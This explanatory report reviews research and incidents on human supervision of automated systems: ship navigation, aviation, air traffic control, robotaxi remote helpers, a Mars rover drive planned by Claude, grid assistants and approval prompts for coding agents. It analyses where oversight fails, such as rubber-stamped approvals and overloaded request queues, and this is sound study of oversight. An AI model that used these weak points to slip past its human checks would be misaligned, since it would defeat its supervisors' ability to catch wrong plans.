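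In a follow-up at a plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything, as their operating rules and training required. The researchers attributed this to the rules and training, not to the display. However, crews who follow an automated procedure step by step add to the shift supervisor's workload. One follow-up is limited evidence, but it suggests that professionals can catch errors that less trained people miss, provided that checking is part of their job.

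### Navigators and autonomous ships

According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, he and his colleagues first observed and interviewed 11 ship navigators to learn how they avoid collisions and what they need to know. They then worked with five navigators to develop displays that revealed the automated system's reasoning in layers.

In the experiment that followed, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They examined the effects of transparency and the complexity of the situation. According to the thesis, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance, but not mental workload.

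This is better evidence than the opinions of the four deck officers, because the study had a controlled comparison and many more participants. The unchanged workload is also encouraging, since the officers' answers had suggested that reading explanations was extra work. But the navigators' task was to interpret the system. Knowing that a plan is based on the other ship holding its course can help a navigator catch a bad turn, though the navigator still has to notice that this assumption is wrong.

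### Pilots choosing a diversion airport

NASA has studied how a person on the ground might help several aircraft at once when their planned airports become unavailable. Its Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner looks at runways within 200 nautical miles of an aircraft, estimates the risk of each from the weather, the terrain, the runway and the aircraft's condition, and recommends the one with the lowest risk.

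Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, had 12 airline pilots work with this planner in 2016. All but one had more than 10,000 hours of flying experience. Each worked through six scenarios under time pressure, with six aircraft to land in each. Every pilot used three versions of the display:

- The basic version showed the recommended airport and runway, the type of approach and the distance.
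- A fuller version added the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, for instance 55%.
- The fullest version also gave the reasons for that figure, such as conditions on the way or on the runway.

Half of the aircraft had a good option, with a chance of success of at least 80%. For the others, even the best option had a chance of only 40 to 65%. The pilots could always open the weather reports and approach charts on which the planner relied, or ask about other airports. The system's log showed how often they did so:

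| | Basic version | Fuller versions |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the planner's data, low-risk aircraft | 62% | 28–34% |
| Opened the planner's data, high-risk aircraft | 65% | 41–44% |
| Looked at other airports, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked at other airports, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76–78% |

The pilots checked the data less often when they saw the planner's risk estimate, and they looked for alternatives mainly when it showed a high risk. They seem to have believed the estimate, but not that the planner had found the best airport.

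The pilots' checking was much the same with and without the written reasons, but their trust was highest when they could read the reasons. In an interview afterwards, one pilot suggested a better way for the planner to make decisions, though the planner already worked in effectively that way.

Sadler and colleagues conclude that transparency also increased agreement with the planner, but their results do not support this. Pilots followed 73 to 95% of the recommendations, depending on the condition, and the differences between displays were not statistically significant. Pilots followed high-risk recommendations less often than low-risk ones (p = 0.046).

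Checking less was sensible in this experiment because the planner always recommended the airport it rated best, and the pilots had five other aircraft waiting. Outside the experiment, the planner might use an old weather report that made a dangerous airport look safe. Suppose this happens with 20 of 1,000 recommendations, and that every pilot who opens the latest report notices the problem. If pilots checked as often as they did for low-risk aircraft, those with the basic display would miss about eight of the 20, and those with a fuller one about 14. The reassuring figure would be based on the same old report, and pilots who saw it would be less likely to open the new one.

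The pilots suggested a way to make checking easier. They wanted the screen to always show weather reports for nearby airports, and to open the charts for the recommended airport along with the recommendation, so that they could see the evidence instead of a summary of it.

### Air traffic controllers and advice in their own style

Air traffic controllers often have their own methods of separating aircraft, and may distrust advice that ignores those methods. In an earlier European project, researchers gave 16 controllers advice, some of which was a disguised replay of their own past solutions. The controllers accepted the replayed advice more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded to it faster.

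A later project, MAHALO, examined whether advice should match the controller's style, come with an explanation, or both. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They analysed data from 32, who had about 19 years of experience on average. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised a system that managed routine traffic and advised a new heading when two aircraft were on course to collide.

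The advice came from one of three models. A personal model imitated the controller's own solutions, a group model imitated those of all the controllers, and an "optimal" model did not use preferences and searched for a safe, efficient route. The researchers combined each model with three displays. The simplest showed the advised heading as a line. The second added the solution space diagram, which marks unsafe headings and speeds, and the third also included text that gave details such as the separation the advice aimed for.

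Matching the controllers' style had inconsistent effects. The researchers measured how far controllers altered the planned separation between the aircraft, which shows how much they disagreed with the advice. These are the average changes, in nautical miles, for the same conflict:

| | Personal | Group | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Sweden | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |

The Italian controllers changed the optimal advice least, while the Swedish controllers changed it most. But the optimal model differed between the two countries. In Italy it advised small turns early and aimed for about 7 miles of separation, while in Sweden its advice came later and aimed for more than 10 miles. The personal models were also unreliable because each relied on only six examples of how a controller had solved a given conflict, and most controllers did not solve it the same way every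 time.

The explanations had no significant overall effect, though controllers tended to agree with the advice less when they had them. Westin and colleagues then divided the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the optimal model's target. When shown more of the explanation, controllers whose habits were close to the model's generally liked the advice as much or more, while the others tended to like it less and change it more. In one Italian scenario with the full explanation, controllers with similar habits typically left the separation unchanged, while the rest changed it by about 2.6 miles.

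These subgroups contained only seven or nine people, and the researchers made many comparisons. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a controller who reads that the advice aims for 6.6 miles can compare this with the margin they prefer. Westin and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for understanding rather than acceptance, since a person who understands advice better may have good reason to reject it.

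That would be valuable in a supervisor if it also worked for bad advice. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, from the European Commission's research service CORDIS, presents this as a thought experiment in which explanations lower controllers' acceptance of a system that works poorly. The actual experiment did not test this, because the advice varied in style, timing and margin but not in whether it was faulty. The Italian controllers could only accept or alter advice, while the Swedish controllers had a reject button.

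Matching a controller's style could even make oversight harder, because a system that has learned from a controller may also have learned the controller's mistakes, which that controller is the least likely to notice. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, another MAHALO paper, instead presents a grid that describes matching advice as the right thing to do and in which the "perfect" system both explains itself and matches the controller.

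### Three reviews, three answers

Single experiments of this size can easily miss an effect or find one by chance, so several researchers have combined them. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 experiments relevant to safety-critical work. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) pooled results statistically from a much larger set. *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, also pooled results statistically, but under stricter rules about which experiments could be compared.

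| | Studies | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 | Promising for situation awareness and performance, with no added workload |
| Sargent and colleagues | 81 | Large gain in accuracy, medium gain in speed, more dependence on the automation |
| Rajabiyazdi | 46 eligible, 10 in one main comparison | No firm conclusion that performance improves on average |

The researchers belong to different groups. Wickens worked on both the 81-study analysis and the Caskade ship experiments, and the description of the analysis's results here comes from Pharmer and colleagues, his co-authors on the ship experiments. Rajabiyazdi belonged to the research group that Skraaning and Jamieson led. In a later talk, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, she summarized the nuclear experiments more harshly than Skraaning and Jamieson had, saying that as automation became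 more capable, people who saw more information performed worst, although their trust was well calibrated. In her own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts, and she found no benefit from showing them the reasons for an aid's conclusion.

### Why the reviews disagree

Rajabiyazdi started with 660 articles and 629 more from their reference lists. She kept only randomized experiments that put people in uncertain situations where they had something to lose, disclosed information about the automation and allowed one of the comparisons she had defined in advance. That left 46 experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. The ten experiments in her main comparison tested the effect of adding a single type of information, such as the automation's status. She handled larger additions separately.

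Limiting the comparison to one added type of information makes the ten experiments more alike, but it also means that they test only a small increase in information. If people need to see both the reasoning and the forecast before they perform much better, these experiments would not show it. The analysis by Sargent and colleagues covered more varied interventions, including raw data, confidence ratings and advance instructions about how the algorithm worked. Rajabiyazdi could not tell on what basis Sargent's team had grouped their studies.

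**What counts as transparency.** Even displays that follow the same scheme can differ. Skraaning and colleagues examined experiments based on the three-level account of transparency and found that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels, or repeated it at several, even among displays from the laboratory that had proposed the scheme. Averaging over such displays can therefore combine different designs under one label.

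The review of 17 experiments found that results varied with the task, the type of automation and how well designers had built the extra information into the displays people already used. Display design might help explain the nuclear results, since the procedure automation had separate screens.

Performance can mean the share of correct decisions, the time a decision takes or the distance between two ships. A display that makes people more accurate but slower improves one measure and worsens another, so a review that combines them may find no effect. Sargent and colleagues treated accuracy and speed separately.

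Pharmer and colleagues' measure of accuracy covers the person and the automation together. If the automation is usually right, people can raise that figure simply by agreeing with it more often, and the same analysis found that people did depend more on transparent automation. They report that the analysis included automation failures as well as normal operation, which is some evidence of a real gain in oversight. But they give a single result for accuracy, so the size of the gain when the automation was wrong is unclear.

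Both statistical reviews had to convert different measures into a common unit, the effect size. Researchers often use Cohen's d, which is the gain divided by a standard deviation, and usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The value of d depends on which standard deviation they use. Suppose a display raises accuracy by 4 percentage points, people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and their individual gains have a standard deviation of 5 points. Dividing by the standard deviation of scores gives a d of 0.4, and dividing by that of gains gives 0.8, so two careful reviewers could call the same result modest or large.

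**Missing and duplicate results.** Some researchers report their results too incompletely for anyone to pool them. If they leave out details mainly when they find no effect, the pooled average will be too high. Rajabiyazdi lists this among the limits of her analysis, and she had not yet tested for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often. Results can also be counted twice. For instance, the trust ratings of NASA's 12 pilots appeared in two papers, and a reviewer who missed the overlap would count 24 pilots.

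### What a new display might do

Designers want to know what effect a display will have in their own control room, and they can't learn that from an average. Rajabiyazdi therefore used a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, comparable display would probably fall. A confidence interval describes only how precisely researchers know the average.

Suppose the average effect in ten experiments is 0.3, and each experiment has about 27 participants. The true effects differ from one display to the next with a standard deviation of 0.5, because the displays and tasks are different. If researchers later found 71 more experiments of the same kind with the same average, the two intervals would change as follows:

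| | 10 experiments | 81 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | −0.09 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.44 |
| 95% prediction interval for a new display | −0.94 to 1.54 | −0.70 to 1.30 |

Part of the disagreement between the reviews could come from the number of experiments. A reviewer with ten experiments cannot rule out that the average gain is zero, while a reviewer with 81 can be confident that displays help on average. But this would not explain why Sargent and colleagues found a large gain and not just a more certain one.

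Adding experiments hardly narrows the prediction interval, because the displays still differ as much as before. In this example, roughly one new display in four would make performance worse, even though the average effect is clearly positive. So an engineer who installs a transparent display would have to test it with the people who will use it.

The ten experiments in Rajabiyazdi's comparison offer even less guidance for licensed crews, because eight required intermediate skill and only one required high skill.

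## What do deployed systems show their supervisors?

Some organizations use displays for human supervisors in their daily operations. Robotaxis are the best-documented case because US lawmakers and regulators asked the companies that run them for details in early 2026.

### Remote helpers for robotaxis

When a driverless taxi meets something its software can't interpret, a person in a remote centre can help. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, has about 70 such helpers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). With one helper for every 43 cars or so, nobody can watch each car the way an officer watches a ship. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and the company's later accounts describe a different arrangement:

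1. The car's software meets an ambiguous scene, such as traffic cones that might close either of two lanes, and sends a question.
2. The system passes the question to a free helper with training in that kind of request.
3. The helper sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The helper can also rewind the video.
4. The helper answers the question, marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, proposes a path.
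5. The car's software decides whether to use the answer.

Here the person proposes and the software accepts or refuses, which is the reverse of the roles on the ship's bridge. Other companies keep the ship's arrangement. Aurora (2026) and six other companies described their systems in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. At Motional, a car in difficulty stops and sends a proposed plan, which the helper can approve or replace with another path. May Mobility's helpers do much the same when a car proposes something outside its pre-approved behaviour. Zoox's tool shows helpers the car's planned actions.

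Markey's staff collected further figures on how long a signal takes to travel between car and helper, and published them in Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*:

| Company | What the helper can do | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, propose a path | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 to the helper, 80 back |
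| May Mobility | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Zoox | See the car's intentions, suggest a path | At worst 333 |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive slowly as a last resort | Not given |
| Aurora (trucks) | Advise | Not given |

Tesla's helpers can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but it wrote to Markey that it had never used the tool outside training.

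Markey's staff treat the variation in delays as a safety problem and point out that no federal standard sets a limit. But the time a helper takes to think probably matters more. Waymo says its helpers answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. A car moving at 25 mph covers less than 3 metres in 250 milliseconds and about 56 metres in five seconds. By then the scene may have changed, so the software has to check the answer against what the car's sensors detect at that moment. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they ask for help, which makes the wait less dangerous.

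Aurora designs its trucks to pull off the road safely if they receive no answer. A wrong answer can therefore do more harm than a missing one, which delays the truck.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An oncoming Waymo car with nobody inside stopped, as state law requires. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the incident by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents.

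Three other drivers passed the bus. The Waymo car then sent a helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver went past, and the helper replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. A month earlier, Waymo had told regulators that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, after Austin's schools reported other Waymo cars passing stopped buses.

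In this case the controller's first choice was right, and human involvement made the outcome worse. An oversight study that counted only the wrong plans people stopped would miss cases like this.

All seven companies had told Markey that their software ignores dangerous advice, and his staff argue that the incident casts doubt on this. The claim is probably true for some dangers and not others. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because its own sensors had detected a cyclist about to ride into that path. In the school bus incident, the software asked a person because it couldn't tell whether the signals were on, so it had little basis for overruling the reply.

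Markey's staff also ask whether a slow connection gave the helper an outdated picture. That seems unlikely, since the helper was in the United States, where Waymo's typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and the bus had its lights on and its arms out before the car sent its question. Investigators have not yet determined the cause. The other drivers may have influenced the helper, since a line of cars passing a bus suggests that it isn't loading. The yes-or-no question may also have contributed, because the helper could answer it from a general impression. Asking separately whether the lights were flashing and whether the arms were out would have directed the helper to two things the video could show.

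### Too many questions at once

Requests for human confirmation can also exceed people's capacity to answer them. On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a helper to confirm that it's safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that requests began to far exceed the usual number at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

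Such a queue can grow quickly. In a hypothetical system, 70 helpers who each need 20 seconds per request can answer 210 requests a minute. If 300 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 90 a minute. After ten minutes, 900 cars are waiting, and the next one has to wait more than four minutes. If helpers then answered in 14 seconds, the queue would stop growing but would not shrink, and they would have less time to look at each scene.

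Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautions that some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic, not dark signals. It has since added an alert for a sudden rise in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. In a marked area, the software makes more of the decision, so cars need to send fewer requests and the queue is shorter.

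### What the companies count

How often helpers step in is still not public. Markey asked each company for this figure and for the share of requests in which a person's input changed the car's plan, and none disclosed the frequency. Waymo called such figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because the software resolves the vast majority before a helper answers. That is a fair point about the software, but without the figures the public cannot work out how many wrong answers helpers give or how many wrong plans they refuse.

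Motional reported that about 90% of its requests for help in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%, because the software had become better at driving round them. As software takes over routine requests, the ones that still reach helpers are more unusual, so helpers' past performance becomes a poorer guide to how they will handle new requests.

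The companies measure their helpers' performance. Waymo scores helpers on correctness and speed, and immediately withdraws a helper's certification after a mistake. Motional checks whether requests end successfully and how quickly. May Mobility searches its records for requests that helpers could have handled better and turns them into training simulations. These checks are sensible, but a wrong approval that happens to end well can be counted as a success.

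Crash figures don't fill the gap. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas, over 127 million miles. That compares the whole system, including its helpers, with ordinary drivers. To find out what the helpers contribute, a researcher would need to compare the same cars with and without them, or with two different displays, and nobody has published such a comparison. Two invented fleets show why it matters:

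| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans sent for approval | 200 | 40 |
| Wrong plans the helpers refused | 160 | 0 |
| Wrong plans the car's final check stopped | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong plans carried out | 10 | 10 |
| Crashes | 1 | 1 |

Fleet A's helpers catch 80% of the wrong plans and fleet B's catch none, but outsiders see only one crash in each. The companies may not know the number in the first row either, because a wrong plan that someone approved looks like a right one if no harm follows. They could estimate the helpers' correct rejection rate by slipping wrong plans into training. Waymo already trains helpers on recordings of real events, so this would need little new equipment.

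### A route for a Mars rover

The engineers who drive the Perseverance rover on Mars have much more time. In December 2025, staff at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, to plan two of the rover's drives. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints, the points the rover must reach in order.

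The engineers could inspect, change or discard the path while the rover waited. They had to find any mistake before sending the commands, because they could not step in quickly enough during the drive. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach the rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so an order to stop would arrive about 40 minutes after the rover sent a picture of a boulder in its path.

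The engineers had two main ways to check the route. They ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked over 500,000 variables to confirm that the rover's software could carry them out. They also compared the route with ground-level pictures from the rover that the model had not seen. These showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow passage more clearly, and the engineers divided that stretch of the route more finely than the model had. Anthropic reports that they otherwise made only minor changes.

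The ground pictures are probably the more useful check on the route. A simulation can reveal a command the rover can't execute, but if it uses the same terrain data as the planner, it will omit any rock missing from those data. The pictures came from a different source, like the radar that let people in the Delft experiment notice a faulty aircraft position.

The rover chose its own route between waypoints, so the engineers did not approve every movement. In NASA's animation of the second drive, black lines mark other routes the rover considered, according to *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*. People on Earth could see those choices only afterwards.

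The rover covered 456 metres over the two drives. This shows that the method can work, but not how reliably the engineers would catch a bad route, because there were only two drives and nobody inserted an error to test them. The claim that the engineers changed little also comes from the model's developer. But a few minor edits are more informative than approval without changes, because they show that the engineers looked closely enough to find something to improve.

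### Ranking remedies for a power grid

Power grid operators have less time than rover engineers but usually more than a robotaxi's helper. Power lines heat up gradually, so operators often have some minutes to relieve a moderate overload. They have to keep the grid safe even if any one line fails, so control rooms routinely use software that simulates the loss of each line and lists the overloads that would follow. The operator then chooses a remedy, such as switching connections in a substation to reroute power, paying power stations to change their output, or cutting the output of a wind farm.

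Assistants that use AI to propose and rank such remedies are still at the research stage. RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, is a partner in AI4REALNET, a European Union project on AI assistance for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. The project develops and tests its assistants on simulated networks, not in daily operation.

An invented example shows what an operator would need to see. Suppose that losing one line would overload another, and the assistant finds three remedies:

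| Remedy | Load on the second line after the failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Switch connections in a substation | 96% of its limit | None |
| Shift output between power stations | 88% | €5,000 |
| Cut a wind farm's output | 82% | €9,000 |

If the designers value each percentage point of load at €300, switching comes first, with the lowest total of €28,800 against €31,400 and €33,600. If they value it at €1,000, cutting the wind farm's output comes first, with €91,000 against €93,000 and €96,000. An operator who saw only the ranking could not tell that it depended on this choice, or that the switching plan would fail if the forecast load was 5% too low. Showing the load and the cost beside each remedy would let the operator judge both the ranking and this risk.

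Researchers at RTE and elsewhere have also studied when an assistant should call for the operator's attention. In the competition "Learning to run a power network with trust", Marot, Donnot and colleagues had software agents operate a simulated grid and raise an alarm in advance when they had little confidence in their proposed actions. Each alarm used part of a fixed budget representing the operator's attention, so an agent that raised alarms constantly would soon run out. San Francisco's dark traffic lights show why such a limit is useful. But the competition represented the operator only as a number, and real operators might ignore a well-timed alarm or be slow to understand it.

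### Software agents that ask permission

Many more people now supervise software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as writing code or booking travel. A coding agent typically shows the command it is about to run or the file change it proposes. The user can approve it, refuse it, or allow all future actions of that kind. Some agents can also show a whole plan for approval before they change anything. The agent waits for a reply, so there is no deadline, but a user with hours of work ahead has a reason to hurry.

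Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. The company published the figure when it introduced a mode that asks much less often, and used it as evidence that people tire of approving. It may be, but careful users would also approve most requests if nearly all of them were sound. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 requests would do harm. Users who approve 930 refuse 70, and those 70 could include all 20 of the harmful requests or none. As with the students in the vehicle experiments, assessing oversight requires separate approval rates for right and wrong requests.

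In another 2026 analysis, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which is higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, closer to veto than approval. This could be more efficient, because experienced users may learn which moments deserve attention. Anthropic doesn't know how many harmful actions went uninterrupted, and the experienced users were different people with different tasks from the new users.

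He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied this kind of supervision in a controlled experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute*. They had 248 people use a language-model agent for six everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan as a series of steps, then carried them out one at a time in a simulation. The researchers varied whether people took part in the planning, the execution, both or neither.

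The agents worked well when the plan was good and people took part in the execution where necessary. But people easily trusted plans that only looked plausible, so involving them in the planning did not reliably improve their trust or their results. One likely reason is that a plan for booking a flight can be reasonable in outline, yet the agent can still enter a wrong detail, such as the date, when it fills in the form. The supervisor has a better chance of catching the mistake at that step. On a ship, that would mean checking the planned turn again once the other vessel has started to move.

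### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets out what supervisors of some AI systems must be able to do. Under Article 14, companies that supply high-risk systems have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
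- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

The item on automation bias requires awareness of the bias, which is weaker than resistance to it. A pilot who knows that people tend to accept a computer's first suggestion may still do so. Similarly, a display that makes output easier to interpret could satisfy Article 14 even if it didn't help people refuse more wrong advice, as was the case with the fuller displays in the vehicle experiments.

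These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in uses that the Act lists, including safety components in the supply of electricity, so a grid assistant could be covered. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, aircraft and ships' equipment, which have their own safety laws, so it excludes many of the controllers that people supervise in vehicles.

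For cars, the United Nations has a more specific rule, Regulation 171, which covers assistance systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible. If a system can start a manoeuvre itself, such as a lane change to overtake, it must tell the driver beforehand and let the driver override it. The regulation also requires systems to monitor whether the driver is paying attention and to warn the driver if not. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, and its robotaxis have no driver to inform.

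The notice matters because it prompts the driver to check for other traffic. Three seconds' warning before a lane change, or about 90 metres of travel at 110 km/h, is enough time to glance at the mirror and over the shoulder. The driver can then see a motorcycle that the car's sensors have missed, because the mirror doesn't depend on those sensors. A longer message explaining why the car plans to overtake could use up the same three seconds. Neither Article 14 nor Regulation 171 sets a minimum share of wrong plans that a supervisor has to stop.
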